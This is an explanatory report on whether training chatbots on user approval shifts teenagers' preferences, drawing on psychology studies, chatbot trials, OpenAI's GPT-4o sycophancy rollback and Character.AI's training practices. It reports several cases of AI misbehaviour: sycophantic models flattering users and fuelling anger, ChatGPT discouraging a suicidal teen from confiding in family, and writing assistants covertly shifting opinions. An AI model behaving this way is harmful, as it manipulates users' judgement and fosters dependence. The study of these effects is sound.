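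### What a choice reveals when a person is unsure

Younger people might follow others because they want to fit in, or because they are less sure of what they like and another person's taste is useful information. Reiter, Moutoussis and colleagues (2021), in *Preference uncertainty accounts for developmental effects on susceptibility to peer influence*, tested whether the second explanation holds for patience. They studied 784 people aged 14 to 24 and retested 569 of them about a year and a half later.

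Participants first made 60 choices between a smaller sum of money today and a larger sum later. They then learned to predict the choices of another person, who was actually a computer simulation either more or less patient than they were. Finally, they chose for themselves again. One of their own choices, picked at random, would be paid out, and they gained nothing by agreeing with the other person.

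The standard formula for the present value V of a reward R after a delay of D days is

V = R / (1 + kD)

where k measures impatience. For someone with a k of 0.02, £20 in 30 days is worth 20/1.6 = £12.50 today, so they should choose it over £10 now. A typical model gives each person one value of k and explains inconsistent choices as random slips. Moutoussis, Dolan and Dayan (2016), in *How People Use Social Information to Find out What to Want*, instead assumed that people are unsure of their own k. In their model, a person has a range of plausible values for ln k, with a centre m and a width u, and draws a new value from this range for each choice. The width is the person's preference uncertainty. The probability of waiting for the larger sum is

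P(wait) = Φ((ln k* − m) / u)

Here k* is the impatience at which the two offers are equally attractive (0.033 for £10 now or £20 in 30 days), and Φ converts a distance on a bell curve into a probability.

Seeing another person's choices gives the participant evidence about what people like them prefer. The participant combines it with what they already believe about themselves, and gives more weight to whichever is more certain. The centre of their range then moves this share of the way towards the other person's:

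share of the gap = u² / (u² + 2σ_r² + σ_o²)

σ_r measures how much the participant expects people in the same group to differ, and σ_o how unsure they still are about the other person's taste. People therefore move furthest when they are unsure of themselves, think the other person is similar to them, and can see clearly what that person wants.

In an invented example, two teenagers both have a central k of 0.02 and meet someone ten times as patient. One is fairly sure of her own patience (u = 0.5) and the other isn't (u = 1.5). With σ_r = 1 and σ_o = 0, the model predicts:

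| | Surer teenager | Less sure teenager |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of waiting for the £20, before | 85% | 63% |
| Share of the gap she moves | 11% | 53% |
| Central k afterwards | 0.015 | 0.006 |
| Uncertainty (u) afterwards | 0.47 | 1.03 |
| Chance of waiting for the £20, afterwards | 95% | 95% |

At first, the less sure teenager's choice is not much more informative than a coin toss. Afterwards, both teenagers wait 95% of the time, so they look equally decided on this choice, although the encounter moved the less sure one more than halfway toward a stranger's taste and made her more certain of what she wants.

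If hearts work in the same way, a single heart from an unsure teenager is weak evidence of what she would choose on another day. Many hearts would give a better estimate of what she typically prefers. But her hearts could become more consistent after a chatbot has influenced her, and a company might mistake this for better data.

### How well the evidence supports the model

In Moutoussis and colleagues' study of 738 people, a model in which people are uncertain of their own tastes fitted better for 64% of participants than a model in which they make random slips, though the average difference in fit was small. Some of what researchers call decision noise in adolescents may therefore be unsettled preference. This matters for training because random slips would only add noise to the feedback, whereas unsettled preferences are also easier to change.

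Reiter and colleagues found that both preference uncertainty and the tendency to shift towards the other person declined with age. The correlations were only −0.15 and −0.10, so age accounted for about 2% and 1% of the differences between people. Many 15-year-olds would therefore be surer of their preferences than many 22-year-olds. Uncertainty correlated much more strongly than age with how far people shifted (above 0.5), and statistically it accounted for the whole effect of age on shifting. Uncertainty also fell within individuals over the year and a half, apparently most among those aged 17 or younger.

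Participants might have become more consistent because they had done the task before. To check this, the researchers gave 55 people an extra session after six months, when practice should already have had an effect. Neither uncertainty nor the tendency to shift had fallen significantly by then, but both had fallen significantly by 18 months, which suggests that the declines came from development.

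The close link between uncertainty and shifting may partly reflect how Moutoussis and colleagues measured uncertainty. They estimated it from all of each person's choices, including those made after the influence, so a large shift could itself raise the estimate. Noise could also look like influence, because extreme answers tend to move back towards the average when people repeat a test, and the researchers placed two-thirds of the simulated partners in that direction. However, Reiter and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which young adults' preferences did not shift when they saw equivalent choices that did not come from another agent.

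In the same earlier experiment, a human-like computer agent with its own preferences shifted participants' patience about as much as a human partner did. People may therefore adopt preferences from a program, such as a chatbot, if they think it has preferences of its own. However, the participants were young adults, and the agent only chose between sums of money.

People may also become surer of their preferences because they are less open to influence, instead of the reverse. *Social learning across adolescence* describes an experiment that varied uncertainty directly and found that young adults followed others more when they were less certain. Ciranka and van den Bos found that younger participants were more uncertain than older ones when they had to learn the odds of a gamble from examples, but not when they could see the odds. Younger participants also gave more weight to other people's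 choices regardless of uncertainty, so not knowing what they want is probably only part of why others influence them more.

Being open to influence may help teenagers. In Reiter and colleagues' study, under-18s who shifted more towards their partners' preferences at the start reported larger improvements in their friendships over the next year and a half. The link was modest (a standardised coefficient of 0.20), and the researchers found no link with smoking, drinking or cannabis use. Participants of all ages shifted more towards partners who were more patient than they were than towards less patient ones. The sample was generally healthy and included few people from the most deprived backgrounds, so the results may differ for teenagers whose friends set worse examples.

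### Attempts to change teenagers' preferences on purpose

Field experiments can show whether a deliberate attempt to change preferences still has an effect weeks or months later. Chicago Booth's *New study finds simple way to inoculate teens against junk food marketing* describes a 2019 trial by Bryan, Yeager and Hinojosa with American eighth graders (usually aged 13 or 14). Some pupils read an exposé of how food companies try to hook customers on junk food, then defaced advertisements to make them truthful. The others had ordinary healthy-eating lessons.

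Over the next three months, boys who had read the exposé bought 31% fewer unhealthy snacks and drinks in the school cafeteria than boys in the comparison group. Girls' purchases were similar in both groups, even though the exposé had given both sexes a more negative gut reaction to junk food. Teenagers' feelings about something can therefore change without their choices changing. The lesson also relied on values that pupils of this age tend to hold already, fairness and independence from adults. It may have changed what junk food meant to them without changing those values or even how much they liked the taste.

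A shorter version in Spain had weaker results. *Effects of a Values Alignment Intervention on the Improvement of Eating Habits* (2025) tested one 50-minute session, half the original length, on 592 pupils aged 12 to 16. A week later, pupils who received it reported eating more fruit and vegetables, but this gain had shrunk slightly by three months. They did not eat less unhealthy food. The pupils reported their own diets, whereas the American result for boys came from cafeteria purchases. The weaker results could be due to the shorter lesson, the measure or the setting, or the original effect may have been unusually large.

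*Long-Term Effectiveness of a Multi-Strategy Choice Architecture Intervention* reports that changing how high schools' online canteen menus presented food increased purchases of healthier "everyday" items by 5.5% after two months, and by more after 15 months. But pupils may have wanted the same foods as before and found the healthier ones easier to order. Nobody could tell from the orders alone whether their tastes had changed. The same would be true of adolescents' reactions to a chatbot that had begun to offer different replies. The paper also cites a review in which only six of 35 studies of school meal programmes measured effects on pupils' choices after a year or more.

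### Telling noise, maturation and influence apart

Suppose Maya prefers a frank reply in March and a flattering one in September. She may have answered carelessly one of those times or had no firm preference. Her preference may have changed because she grew older, and would have changed without the chatbot. Or the chatbot, a friend or something she watched may have influenced her.

Noise is the easiest of these to measure in a chatbot's records. A company could show users the same pair of replies twice within a few days and count how often they reverse their choice. It could repeat the question after several months and again later, and use Kiley and Vaisey's comparison of three answers to see which changes last. A weakness of their method is that the constant α absorbs any change that moves everyone in the same direction by the same amount. Growing up could produce such a change, and so could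 a chatbot that praised all its users in the same way.

To separate influence from maturation, the company would need to assign teenagers at random to different versions of the chatbot. For example, one group could use a version trained on hearts for six months while another used a version without that training. Both groups would judge the same fixed pairs of replies, so that differences in what each version wrote could not affect the comparison. Everyone would then use the same version for three months and judge the pairs again. With invented results, the share of choices in favour of the flattering reply might be:

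| First version used | At the start | After six months | After three more months on the same version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on hearts | 50% | 60% | 56% |
| Not trained on hearts | 50% | 53% | 54% |

Both groups grew older by the same amount, so maturation cannot explain the gap of seven percentage points after six months. That gap is the effect of training on hearts, and two points of it remain at the end. The three-point rise in the second group could come from maturation, events outside the experiment or chatbot use in general. To find out, researchers would need a third group that didn't use the chatbot, which would approximate the inaction baseline. Noise would make all these differences harder to detect, but it wouldn't create a gap between large groups assigned at random.

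*Monitoring Attitudes Over Time* (2025) considers whether repeated interviews change people's attitudes by leading them to reflect on a subject. A company could check for this by questioning some teenagers only at the end and comparing their answers with the others'. It should also look beyond the averages. *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data* (Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey, 2025) points out that earlier methods could not distinguish a small change in many people from a large change in a few. A seven-point gap, for example, might mean that a small group of teenagers had come to want flattery almost every time.

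Including adults in the same experiment would show whether teenagers' preferences move further than adults' do. The experiment would need about 780 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as weak as the −0.10 that Reiter and colleagues found between age and susceptibility. It could also test their explanation that uncertainty makes people easier to influence. If that is right, the users who reversed their choices most often at the start should move furthest towards whatever their version of the chatbot favours, regardless of age.

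## Experiments on what people prefer from chatbots and what use does to them

Adolescents might choose different replies than adults do. Separately, using a chatbot might change what people choose later. In experiments so far, adolescents have chosen between two chatbots after reading sample conversations, and adults have used randomly assigned chatbots for up to four weeks.

### The chatbot that 11- to 15-year-olds preferred

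In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed two short conversations to 284 pairs of American parents and adolescents aged 11 to 15. In both, a student complains that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project, and the chatbot encourages the student to talk to the group. The "relational" chatbot sounds like a close friend and tells the student that it cares and is always there to listen. The "transparent" chatbot is also kind, but it points out that AI doesn't experience feelings and talks about students in general.

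Of the 253 adolescents who expressed a preference, 67% chose the relational chatbot, 14% chose the transparent one and 19% liked both equally. Another 27 wanted to talk to neither, and four were unsure. Parents preferred the relational chatbot to the transparent one by a smaller margin, 53% to 29%.

The parents were choosing for their children, so this difference doesn't show that adolescents and adults want different things from a chatbot. The parents may also have been influenced by the wording of their answer options, which described one chatbot as a friendly "best-friend" and the other as an honest "helper". The adolescents' options had only the letters A and B.

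The adolescents also rated each chatbot from 1 to 5:

| Average rating | Relational | Transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Likeable | 4.38 | 3.77 |
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 |

Adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot had poorer family relationships, according to their parents, and reported more stress and anxiety than those who preferred the transparent one. On scales with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, the relational group scored 46.6 for family relationships, 51.3 for anxiety and 55.8 for stress, compared with 51.9, 44.9 and 51.6 for the transparent group. The relational group's friendships were poorer than those of adolescents who liked both chatbots equally, but not significantly poorer than the transparent group's. Depressive symptoms did not differ significantly.

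These links are modest, with preference accounting for at most about 5% of the variation in any score. Only about 35 adolescents preferred the transparent chatbot. The relational group's anxiety was close to the population average, so the groups differed mainly because the transparent group's anxiety was unusually low.

Kim and colleagues measured everything at one time, so they can't tell whether poor relationships lead adolescents to prefer a friend-like chatbot. More than half of the adolescents had already used an AI companion app, which could have shaped their preferences or affected their relationships. The adolescents also read the conversations instead of having them, and an adolescent might enjoy reading warm replies to somebody else but find them irritating in her own conversation. The relational chatbot also gave more praise, calling the student "super brave", so some adolescents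 may have preferred it more for the flattery than for the closeness.

### Was the relational chatbot more helpful?

Kim and colleagues conclude that adolescents found the two chatbots similarly helpful, although the helpfulness ratings (4.29 and 3.88) differed more than the trust ratings did. The difference in helpfulness was not statistically significant in their main analysis, which adjusted for background characteristics such as age (p = 0.082), but this doesn't show that the ratings were equal.

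Their additional analyses gave conflicting results. The relational chatbot was clearly more helpful after they adjusted for companion-app use or for a diagnosis of depression or anxiety, but not after they adjusted for autism or for how often the adolescents used ChatGPT. It is odd that the results changed so much, because each adolescent rated both chatbots and so had the same background both times. One possible explanation is that the researchers did not first centre characteristics such as age on their averages. Without centring, this kind of analysis can end up testing the difference for a person with a value of zero, which for age means a newborn.

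Without any adjustment, the published averages, spreads and correlations imply a difference more than five times its standard error, so the adolescents probably did find the relational chatbot more helpful, by about 0.4 points. Training on these adolescents' answers would have favoured the friend-like chatbot whether a company asked if they liked a reply or if it was helpful. Asking about helpfulness instead of liking may therefore not keep a company from rewarding false friendship.

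### What a reward model would learn from these choices

Among adolescents who didn't like both chatbots equally, about 169 preferred the relational conversation and 35 the transparent one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model trained on these choices would score the relational conversation ln(169/35), or about 1.6 points, above the transparent one. With the parents' choices, about 141 to 76, the gap would be about 0.6. Training on either group's choices would make a chatbot more like a friend, but the adolescents' choices would have a stronger effect.

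A single pair of conversations wouldn't reveal which features people had chosen. The reward model might assign higher scores for the promise of constant availability, the praise, or just the exclamation marks, which also became more common when Meta trained on hearts. With many varied pairs, it could learn which features predict a choice, but not why people made it.

Training could also teach a chatbot to treat some adolescents differently, as it did with susceptible users in Williams and colleagues' simulations. If adolescents with difficult home lives mention their families in their messages, the chatbot could learn to offer them the most friendship, and they might also be the most likely to come to depend on it. Their greater dependence is conjecture, because Kim and colleagues did not measure dependence.

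### Why adults choose a chatbot that agrees with them

Many adults also prefer a chatbot that takes their side. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 American adults discuss a personal situation with three unlabelled versions of a chatbot. One affirmed the user's views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. After three turns with each, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the affirming version, compared with the third expected by chance.

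People who chose the sycophantic version were more likely than others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. A company that trained on such choices would therefore reward the feeling of being understood more than the quality of the advice. However, almost half of the participants chose a version that did not simply agree with them.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found similar preferences in experiments with 2,405 American adults, whose average age was 38. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either defended or criticised what they had done. Compared with people whose chatbot criticised them, those whose chatbot defended them rated its replies about 9% higher in quality and their likelihood of using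 it again 13% higher. They also trusted it more, and many described it as objective or fair.

### What agreement does to people's judgement

The same conversations affected how people saw their conflicts. Participants who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves as more in the right than those who had talked to the critical one, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour.

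Cheng and colleagues found larger effects when people imagined themselves in somebody else's conflict. The conflicts came from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Participants who read a sycophantic reply felt 43% to 62% more in the right than those who read a critical one. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, half of those who had read a sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who had read a critical one.

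According to the preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the researchers told one version of the live chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. There was no neutral version, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from agreement and how much from criticism. The researchers also couldn't check who had been in the right in the participants' own conflicts, so a greater willingness to apologise wasn't always an improvement.

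In an additional study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who had used the neutral one. The two teams asked different questions, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but some of the effect Cheng and colleagues found may come from their critical chatbot making people doubt themselves.

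Cheng and colleagues also varied the tone of the replies and whether participants thought a person or an AI had written them. Neither change significantly altered how agreement affected people's judgement. This suggests a limit to what a transparent style could achieve for adolescents. Reminding Maya that she is talking to an AI might make her feel less close to it, but might not stop its agreement from convincing her that the quarrel was entirely her friend's fault.

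If that happened, she might go on to heart only the replies that agreed with her, but none of these experiments followed people long enough to test this.

### Four weeks with a relationship-seeking chatbot

Two randomised trials with British adults aged 18 or over provide stronger evidence that use changes what people want. Both are reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). In one, 2,028 people signed up to talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, another 1,506 people used a chatbot in a single session and answered more questions about a month later.

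The researchers varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship, for example by expressing emotion, claiming to have had human experiences or showing a personal interest in the user. Written instructions would have been easy for users to override by asking the chatbot to behave differently. The researchers instead changed the model's activations, the numbers it computes partway through processing a text:

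new activations = original activations + λ × v

Here v is a steering vector, a list of numbers that the researchers trained on pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding. Adding v makes relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it makes relationship-avoiding ones more likely. The multiplier λ sets the strength, and the trials used five values from −1 to 1.

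The main comparison is between people whose chatbot had a positive λ and those whose chatbot had a negative one. All ratings are on scales from 0 to 100:

| What participants rated | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, first session | About +11 |
| How engaging it was, twentieth session | About +4 |
| How helpful it was, on average | +0.2 (not significant) |
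| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations had ended | +6.0 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

Participants rated the relationship-seeking chatbot 0.17 points less engaging with each session, a drop of about 3 points over the month. Ratings of the relationship-avoiding chatbot rose slightly faster than that. The gap therefore closed at least as much because people came to find the relationship-avoiding chatbot more engaging as because they tired of the other one.

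Participants grew sadder over the month when each week's conversations ended, whichever version they used, and their sadness increased faster with relationship-seeking versions. Much of the increase came in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. The researchers classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because their sadness at parting grew while their enjoyment declined. About one additional person showed these signs for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking chatbot. The classification relies on trends in a few ratings and isn't a diagnosis. The researchers paid participants to return, so the trial can't show who would have come back without payment.

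The result on future companionship is the closest to a preference shift. The question was about AI companionship in general, not only the chatbot in the trial, and the researchers adjusted for participants' earlier answers. The difference was 5.8 points (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 8.5). A single session had no significant effect a month later, which suggests that repeated use mattered. However, a relationship-avoiding chatbot may have put some people off AI companionship, so the 5.8 points measure the difference between two kinds of use, not the difference from the inaction baseline.

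The relationship-seeking chatbot improved participants' mood immediately after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month. At the end, their emotional and social health did not differ significantly from that of people who had used a relationship-avoiding chatbot. Participants therefore seem to have wanted more companionship for some reason other than an improvement in their lives.

If a company collected ratings from first conversations, the relationship-seeking chatbot's advantage would be almost three times as large as in ratings from the twentieth. Collecting ratings later would correct some of this, but not if the company asked users whether they wanted to continue. The relationship-seeking chatbot might still do better on that question after people had begun to enjoy it less.

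Training on such ratings wouldn't necessarily keep making a chatbot more intimate, because people liked a moderately relationship-seeking version best. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was slightly less relationship-seeking than that version, so training on users' ratings could still make a chatbot more relationship-seeking. The steering vector also made the model more sycophantic, so the trial can't fully separate the effects of relationship-seeking from those of sycophancy.

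### Three weeks of advice from a sycophantic chatbot

Ibrahim and colleagues ran a similar trial to study agreement. They assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about situations in which the user was considering, or had already done, something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

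Participants generally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but those with the sycophantic chatbot preferred this less strongly than those with the neutral one, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. The sycophantic chatbot group was also slightly less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, although they spent about as much time with other people. Both differences are around 0.2 standard deviations.

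The change in where people would go for advice is weaker evidence of a preference shift than the result on companionship. Participants said how inclined they were to consult the particular chatbot they had used, and the difference appeared early in the trial. They may have wanted the same things as before and found that one chatbot provided more of them. Lower satisfaction with other people is harder to explain that way. The chatbot may have changed the standard by which participants judged a conversation. The difference in satisfaction fits this explanation, because it was statistically accounted for in part by how close the chatbot came to making people feel as understood as their friends and family did.

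The two trials differed in how such use developed. In the British trial, people felt less understood by their chatbot as the weeks passed, especially if it was relationship-seeking. In the American trial, they felt more understood, especially by the sycophantic version. A chatbot's agreement may stay appealing longer than its displays of friendship, or the difference may come from the topics, since all the American participants discussed personal problems, whereas half of the British ones debated government policy.

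### Opinions that change without people noticing

Teenagers use AI for schoolwork far more often than for emotional support, so help with writing may influence more of them than companionship does. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences, which the researchers had secretly set up to argue for one side or the other. The assistant's position influenced what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

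*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a larger study with 2,582 participants, repeated this with other topics. The topics included the death penalty, standardised tests in schools and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. An earlier version of the study, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, reports that most participants were unaware of what was happening. Scientific American reports that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect.

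*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this might happen. People who write with AI suggestions spend less effort retrieving ideas from memory and more on judging and developing the ideas in front of them. A teenager who hasn't yet formed a view on the death penalty might therefore base her first one on the assistant's suggestions.

These studies measured opinions on public questions, not preferences about chatbots, and did so soon after people wrote. The researchers also chose the bias, so the experiments don't show that training on feedback would create one. But they do reveal a problem with using feedback as a safeguard, because people are unlikely to give a thumbs-down to influence they haven't noticed.

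### Who is most affected

Kim and colleagues' results suggest that adolescents with poorer relationships are more drawn to a friend-like chatbot. The adult experiments give little support for the idea that such a chatbot also changes them more. In the three-week trial, the sycophantic chatbot's effects on the main outcomes were no stronger in people with weaker social networks, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI advice. Cheng and colleagues also found that a sycophantic reply affected people's judgement across demographic groups and personalities, though in one experiment it made people with positive attitudes to AI feel even more in the right.

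Loneliness could still matter by affecting how much people use a chatbot. If each conversation affects all users about equally, a lonely teenager who has one every night will be influenced more than a classmate who has one a month. A company that measured only the effect of each conversation would find no especially vulnerable group, even though some users were changing much more than others.

Younger British adults were more likely than older ones to have used AI for companionship or emotional support before the trial, with the odds falling by about 2% for each year of age. But the trials can't show how strongly the same chatbot would affect a 14-year-old. The effect might be larger, because other people's opinions influence younger adolescents more than adults. However, an adolescent's wishes may also change again sooner after she stops using the chatbot. Kim and colleagues call for studies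 that follow young people through repeated conversations, which could measure how far their wishes move and how long the change lasts.

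## What is known from chatbots and feeds that teenagers have used

Researchers have not yet followed teenagers through months of chatbot conversations, but teenagers have used commercial chatbots for years, some of which learn from their users. Outsiders know about that training mainly from companies' own explanations, interviews with employees and court filings. OpenAI has explained what happened when it trained ChatGPT partly on users' ratings. Court filings about Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, include a figure for how many of its accounts belong to minors. Social-media feeds have a longer record, which includes a direct comparison between what engagement-based ranking shows people and what they say they want.

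### The thumbs-up reward in GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Three days later, OpenAI began withdrawing the update because the chatbot had become sycophantic. The chatbot flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. OpenAI already used reward signals such as whether a reply was correct, helpful and safe. The April update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

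An invented example shows how changes that are harmless separately can do this in combination. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 1 point and a flattering reply 0.6. Two new signals each give the honest reply 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. The total depends on the weights:

| Weights | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal only | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Main signal 70%, one new signal 30% | 0.82 | 0.69 |
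| Main signal 40%, two new signals 30% each | 0.64 | 0.78 |

Training would still favour honesty if the company tried either new signal alone, but it would favour flattery if the company used both. OpenAI has not published its actual weights, and some of its changes may not have been reward signals.

The available accounts differ on how much the ratings mattered. In an earlier explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Its longer account says only that the ratings probably amplified the shift. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports a firmer conclusion by OpenAI's teams, that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. None of the three accounts describes retraining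 the update without the thumbs-up reward, which would have isolated its effect. The reward is therefore a likely cause of the sycophancy, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how much it contributed.

### Why testing did not stop the release

The model generally did well on OpenAI's automatic tests of its abilities and behaviour. The company's safety tests focused on malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy but did not require new versions to pass a test for it before release. Some experts who tried the update by hand said it felt slightly off.

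OpenAI also gave the update to a small share of users and compared their thumbs-up ratings, choices between pairs of replies, and patterns of use. Users seemed to like it, so the company released it. But the same kind of feedback had helped train the model. The live test was a poor check for flattery because a chatbot that has learned to get thumbs-ups will tend to do well on a test that counts them, even if it gets them by flattering users.

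The journalists add that OpenAI tried several candidate versions on users. Four employees told them that users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate people and keep them talking, but OpenAI released it anyway. By then the rate of daily or weekly return had become an important measure within the company. A spokesperson told the newspaper that OpenAI pays attention to whether people return because it shows that ChatGPT is useful.

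OpenAI looked at return visits when comparing finished versions, though nobody has reported that it used them as a reward during training. The simulations by Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection of this kind can have an effect similar to using return visits as a reward.

High use is also an ambiguous sign of success. In a month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 981 people used ChatGPT daily. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though this may be because unhappy people used it more.

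### From withdrawal to the next model

OpenAI completed the release on a Friday and had decided by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the chatbot's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. Afterwards it added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

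Some users immediately complained in public about the flattery, although users in the live test had liked the same version. This looks like misreporting, but the users who complained may not have been the ones who left thumbs-ups, and the two groups may have had different preferences.

HH was in use for only a few days, too short a time to show whether sycophancy changes what people want. The previous version, which OpenAI restored, is more relevant because the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the last couple of updates had both been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it remained the default until August, when OpenAI replaced it with the less validating GPT-5. Some users then complained that the new model was cold and that they had lost a friend. Months of conversation with the older model may have taught them to want warmth from a chatbot, or they may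 have wanted it all along, and their complaints would be the same either way. OpenAI responded by letting customers choose a friendlier personality, and in October it set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

### What OpenAI's accounts reveal about teenagers

OpenAI gives no ages for the people who rated replies, took part in the live test or complained. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, and surveys make it almost certain that many were teenagers. Some of their thumbs-up ratings could have contributed to the new reward signal, but the company has not said whether it removed minors' ratings first. It may not have been able to do so reliably, since in late 2025 it was still preparing age verification and a more restricted model for teenagers.

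The same investigation describes a California teenager, Adam Raine, who began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024 and talked to it about suicide from March 2025. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from confiding in his family. He died on 11 April, two weeks before OpenAI released HH, so that update cannot have contributed. His parents sued over what the chatbot wrote to him. No one can tell from the conversations whether its replies came from training on users' approval, from another part of its training, or from a weakening of its safeguards, which OpenAI admits can happen in long conversations.

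### How Character.AI trained its models

Character.AI, founded in 2021 by two former Google engineers, lets people chat with characters that they or others have invented. It also built its own language models, so it could use those chats to improve them. The venture capital firm a16z, an investor in Character.AI, praised companies that feed user engagement back into their models in "a magical data feedback loop", but it was arguing for a type of business rather than describing how Character.AI trained its models.

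Character.AI's own statements are better evidence. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that the company's training disclosure acknowledges that it trains models on users' interactions and that the data may contain personal information. DeleteMe, a privacy company, adds that Character.AI says it takes steps to remove such information before training, and that it lets people in the UK and the European Economic Area opt out. According to a company blog post summarised in *Character.AI’s Kaiju* (Ellis, 2025), Character.AI tuned one family of its models with reinforcement learning based on user feedback.

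Training on "interactions" can mean training a model to imitate the text of conversations, or using users' ratings and behaviour to decide which replies to reinforce. Only the second is training on approval, though the first can pass on the effects of approval if the company selects popular conversations to imitate. None of these accounts includes the weight given to any feedback signal or separates minors' feedback from adults'.

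According to Jones, Kentucky alleges more specifically that the company failed to get parents' consent for children under 13, used minors' personal and emotional disclosures to improve its model, and concealed this. If that is right, minors' messages influenced the model, but it would still be unclear whether their approval of its responses did.

### The ban on open-ended chat

In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters by late November. In *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, Giella quotes the company as saying that its measures are in many respects more conservative than its peers'.

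Kentucky disputes how much changed. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in January, alleges that children could still reach open-ended chats by entering a false birthdate. The state also objects that minors kept access to Stories, a feature in which they set up scenes between characters. These are a plaintiff's claims, not court findings.

A ban of this kind reduces the new feedback that minors supply but does not affect feedback the company had already collected. A model trained in 2024 stays the same when teenagers leave in 2025, and later models may behave similarly if the company builds on it or trains on its conversations. If a teenager gets around the ban with a false birthdate, the company will record her reactions as an adult's.

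### How many accounts belonged to minors

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and put its business up for auction. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected in late November. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), which summarises their case, says the sale as then proposed would have included the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The account total seems to come from the company, since Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that an earlier filing by the states cited company records for a figure of 21.6 million.

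Minors therefore held about 10% of the accounts. This is the closest thing to a published age breakdown for a chatbot company that trains on its users' interactions, but the true share could be much higher. If one in ten of the accounts registered to adults really belonged to a minor, minors would hold 19% of the total. Accounts are also a poor measure of feedback, because some people open several, many are unused, and some users give far more feedback than others.

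### What the auction transferred

The states asked the court to exclude certain sensitive data, and the models trained on it, from the sale. They pointed out that US regulators have ordered other companies to destroy models built from improperly obtained data.

Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the bankruptcy auction for Character.AI's app, brand and AI models with an offer of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to the company's 2 December announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won a licence to some of the company's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. The court still has to approve both sales, at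 a hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

Under the terms, Smirks and Pangs will not receive under-18 users' accounts or any data associated with them. This meets the states' demand to leave out children's chats, at least for accounts the company recognises as children's. The buyer will receive the models, however, and the announcement makes no exception for models trained on minors' conversations, so the buyer could still receive the results of such training.

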